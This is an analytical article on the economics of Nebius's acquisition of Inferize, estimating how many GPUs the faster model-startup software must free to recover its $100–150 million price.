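An idle GPU does little harm to a company with others free to serve the next customer, but it means a lost sale for a company that has sold all its capacity. Nebius has been close to that position for at least a year. On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, management described capacity as "the main bottleneck to revenue growth", according to Statementdog's transcript, *Nebius Group NV (NBIS) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. In February 2026, Nebius said that demand still exceeded capacity and that it was operating at peak utilization, according to Berman's *Nebius Stock Edges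 Lower After Q4 Results* (2026). Peak utilization probably means that customers had rented nearly all the GPUs, but they may not have kept them busy.

More money doesn't solve this quickly. Nebius has contracts for 4 gigawatts of power and wants 5 by the end of 2026. The Energy Mag's *nebius group reports 454 revenue growth in q2 2026* points out that contracted power means commitments for land and electricity, not GPUs that are already running. A GPU that Token Factory no longer needs as a spare already has its power, building and network.

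Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with dedicated capacity at the New Jersey site, and a few hundred freed GPUs scattered among Token Factory's servers can't replace a late data hall. These GPUs are more useful for Token Factory's own customers and for companies that rent a few servers at a time.

The fall in Nebius's share price also makes it harder to raise money. Earlier in the year Nebius raised about $2.8 billion by selling 12.7 million shares at an average of $223.60. At $107.13 a share, it would have to sell more than twice as many to raise the same amount. Nebius expects customers' advance payments, loans secured on contracts and its own cash to cover 75% to 85% of its 2027 capital spending, which leaves $6 billion to $11 billion to find elsewhere. Earning more from GPUs it already owns is therefore more attractive than it was in the summer, although no plausible gain from faster starts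 would fill much of that gap.

### How many GPUs the purchase has to free

At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, a GPU rented for a whole year earns $26,280. The press estimates that Nebius paid $100 million to $150 million, which equals the revenue from about 3,800 to 5,700 GPU-years, or from 1,300 to 1,900 GPUs rented for three years.

Nebius's recent prices are probably higher. The contracts it signed in the third quarter bring in more than $25 million a year per megawatt of capacity, according to ServerNews. A recent Nvidia system needs very roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and the GPU's share of the other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 500 GPUs. Each would bring in $50,000 a year, or about $5.70 an hour. The hourly figure would be $4.30 if each GPU needed 1.5 kilowatts and $7.10 if it needed 2.5.

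Nebius has already paid for an idle GPU, so only the extra cost of using it needs to be subtracted from this income. Most of that cost is electricity. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 2 kilowatts costs 20 cents an hour. This is an overestimate, because a GPU with a loaded model uses a good deal of power even when it is mostly idle.

The number of GPUs that Nebius must free to recover the price is:

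N = P / (8,760 × Y × u × (r − c))

P is the purchase price, Y is the number of years the benefit lasts, u is the share of the freed time that Nebius sells, r is the rental price per hour, and c is the extra running cost per hour. The table uses three years for Y, 20 cents for c, and the full range of press estimates.

| Rental price per GPU-hour | GPUs needed if all the freed time sells | GPUs needed if half of it sells |
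|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 2,900–4,400 | 5,900–8,800 |
| $3.00 | 1,400–2,000 | 2,700–4,100 |
| $5.70 | 700–1,000 | 1,400–2,100 |

The lowest price accounts for the possibility that today's shortage won't last. Nebius's shares fell 17% on 1 July 2026, partly because investors feared that Meta would rent out spare computing power, according to Benzinga's *Nebius Extends Slide as Competition Fears Overshadow Rapid Capacity Growth* (2026). Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, estimated that Meta could earn $10 billion to $20 billion a year this way. Supply on that scale could lower the price of every GPU-hour, including those Inferize's software frees.

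The calculation also leaves out the engineers' pay. If each of the 17 costs Nebius $500,000, the team costs $8.5 million a year, and Nebius needs another 180 GPUs to cover it at $5.70 per hour, or 350 at $3. If the team also works on other parts of Token Factory, as Nebius intends, only part of that cost should count against faster starts.

The price is small for Nebius, at about 0.4% to 0.6% of its planned capital spending for 2026. In the third quarter, Nebius spent $7.30 billion on equipment and other long-term assets, or about $79 million a day, so Inferize cost less than two days' spending. The purchase would be worth the money if the software made all the equipment Nebius bought in 2026 0.6% more productive.

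But most of that equipment probably isn't for Token Factory. If Token Factory gets a tenth of it, the necessary gain there rises to between 4% and 6%, and if it gets a fiftieth, to between 19% and 28%.

Nebius could also have spent the money on more GPUs. It estimates that comparable contracts of one to three years now bring in enough revenue to repay the investment in 19 months, down from 22. If those contracts also earn $25 million a year per megawatt, a megawatt costs about $40 million to build and equip. The price of Inferize would then have bought 2.5 to 3.8 megawatts, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 GPUs. Matching the return on those GPUs is harder than recovering the price over three years, because the GPUs would pay for themselves in 19 months. But new GPUs have to wait for a building and a power connection.

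### Who gains when a GPU becomes free

The most serious problem for the deal is that Nebius earns the same from customers on long contracts however slowly their models start. At the end of September, Nebius had about $38.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver, around three times its planned revenue for 2027. S&P Global (2026) put Nebius's long-term agreements at more than $45 billion in June, including up to $27 billion from Meta.

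How much this limits the benefit depends on the size of Token Factory, but Nebius has not published Token Factory's share of revenue or GPUs. Berman reports that the core AI cloud business brought in about 94% of group revenue in the last quarter of 2025, but that figure doesn't separate managed inference from GPU rental.

If Token Factory brought in a hypothetical 5% of the revenue planned for 2027, or about $625 million, and earned $50,000 per GPU, it would use 12,500 GPUs. Nebius would have to free 6% to 8% of them to recover the purchase price at $5.70 per GPU-hour. If Token Factory brought in only 1%, it would use 2,500 GPUs, and Nebius would have to free 28% to 41% of them. Selling tokens can earn more per GPU than renting. Token Factory would then use fewer GPUs for the same revenue, and Nebius would have to free a higher percentage of them.

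Freeing 6% to 8% looks achievable. In Liu and Hu's simulation, about half the replicas that the forecasting software kept running were there only so that users wouldn't have to wait three minutes for a new one to start. To free 28% to 41%, Token Factory would need to have a reserve that size and eliminate most of it across the whole service. Nebius hasn't said how many spare GPUs it keeps.

Customers with dedicated endpoints pay for spare replicas while they run. If they trust Nebius to start a replica in 20 seconds, they can shut down the spares and pay less. Faster starts would then reduce Nebius's revenue until it found another user for those GPUs. It could probably do that easily during a GPU shortage, but in a glut it would lose revenue and gain little in return.

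Nebius also needs buyers for the freed GPU time. If it can cut the reserve permanently, it can sell those GPUs around the clock. GPUs that become free only when traffic is low are harder to sell, because many other services are quiet at the same hours. The companies now paying in advance for one to three years of capacity are also unlikely to want a few GPUs overnight. Nebius could use them for work that can wait, such as processing a large document archive, but customers usually expect a lower price for that.

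Nebius's plans for managed inference reasonably answer much of this. On the 2025 call, management said its main focus was its own AI cloud business and that the very large contracts helped build it faster. In early 2026 it still wanted to be able to take on customers who share capacity and bring higher margins, according to Futurum Group's *Nebius Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Show AI Cloud Capacity Scaling*. Nebius plans for about four times as much revenue in 2027 as in 2026, so even if Token Factory only keeps its present share, a given percentage saving would be worth roughly four times as much, as long as prices hold.

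Faster starts may also attract customers who care more about reliability than about idle GPUs. Nebius can't safely promise to handle a sudden surge in traffic while a new replica takes minutes to start. If it could make that promise, some companies might choose Token Factory over a cheaper rival. Companies with occasional traffic could shut their endpoints down completely between uses, as long as the shared pool had GPUs available when they needed them again.

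Nebius would need $70 million to $105 million of extra revenue a year, less than 1% of the revenue planned for 2027, to recover the price of Inferize in three years. This estimate assumes the extra revenue earns the same adjusted EBITDA margin as Nebius's third-quarter revenue, 47%. Adjusted EBITDA measures profit before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment, so it leaves out the cost of the GPUs that serve the new customers. Including that cost would raise the revenue needed.

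A new customer also adds little while Nebius is sold out, since it takes GPUs that someone else would have rented. Freed GPUs are most valuable during a shortage, while a better service is most valuable when customers have plenty of providers to choose from. The purchase's value therefore depends less on the shortage than the break-even table suggests, though nobody outside Nebius can say how many customers would change provider over start times.

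### What Nebius could have achieved without Inferize

Inferize deserves credit for only part of the difference between a slow start and a fast one, because Nebius could have used public methods to remove some of the delay without the acquisition.

The example service from earlier needs 120 spare GPUs with a 300-second start and 16 with a 30-second start, so the faster start frees 104. At $5.70 per GPU-hour, seven to ten such services would recover the purchase price over three years. But faster disks and saved compiled code already cut the start in that example to 84 seconds and the reserve to 40 GPUs, so getting to 30 seconds frees only another 24. If Nebius would have reached 84 seconds without the purchase, it would need 29 to 44 such services to recover the price.

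The truth is probably in between, because Nebius's engineers would have needed time to do this work. If Inferize gave Nebius a one-year head start, the purchase accounts for 104 GPUs in the first year and 24 in each of the next two. The number of services needed is then 14 to 21.

Few customers are that big. Revolut's support chat averages about one ticket every two seconds, and the example service gains that much traffic every second while demand is rising. Nebius would need several very large applications or, more realistically, thousands of smaller customers sharing replicas.

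Rivals can use the public methods too. Runpod's 91-second start, Alibaba's 2.6-fold gain from HydraServe and the delays of up to 20 seconds on Google's serverless platform come from different models and hardware, so they can't be ranked, and there is no start time for Token Factory to compare with them. They do show that other providers are already working on faster starts and that Inferize's software has to beat more than an untuned copy of vLLM.

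Rivals can also buy a team. Prime Intellect, another AI infrastructure company, bought an inference startup in October 2026, the same month as the Inferize deal, and CoreWeave has acquired several software companies. Such purchases could weaken Nebius's position even if they don't produce faster starts. A provider that gets more tokens from each GPU can keep more spare capacity without raising prices, and its customers would hardly notice that its models start slowly.

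The present software alone therefore seems unlikely to give Nebius a lasting lead. The engineers could extend the lead if they keep shortening starts as models and GPUs change, which fits the view that Nebius paid mostly for the team. But the break-even calculation doesn't require a permanent lead. Nebius would still save on idle GPUs after competitors catch up, although competition may then force it to pass some of the savings on to customers through lower prices.

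### Progress since October

Two months after the purchase, there is no public sign that Inferize's software is running in Token Factory. Nebius has not published a startup time or announced a new guarantee for dedicated endpoints. This is not surprising so early, because Nebius bought a prototype that has to work with dozens of models and several types of GPU before customers can depend on it.

Nebius's accounts may never show whether the acquisition was worth its price. To recover that price over three years, the deal has to add only $33 million to $50 million a year, less than half a percent of the revenue Nebius plans for 2027. Each delayed megawatt costs Nebius $25 million a year at recent contract prices, so a small change in a construction schedule could hide the entire benefit.
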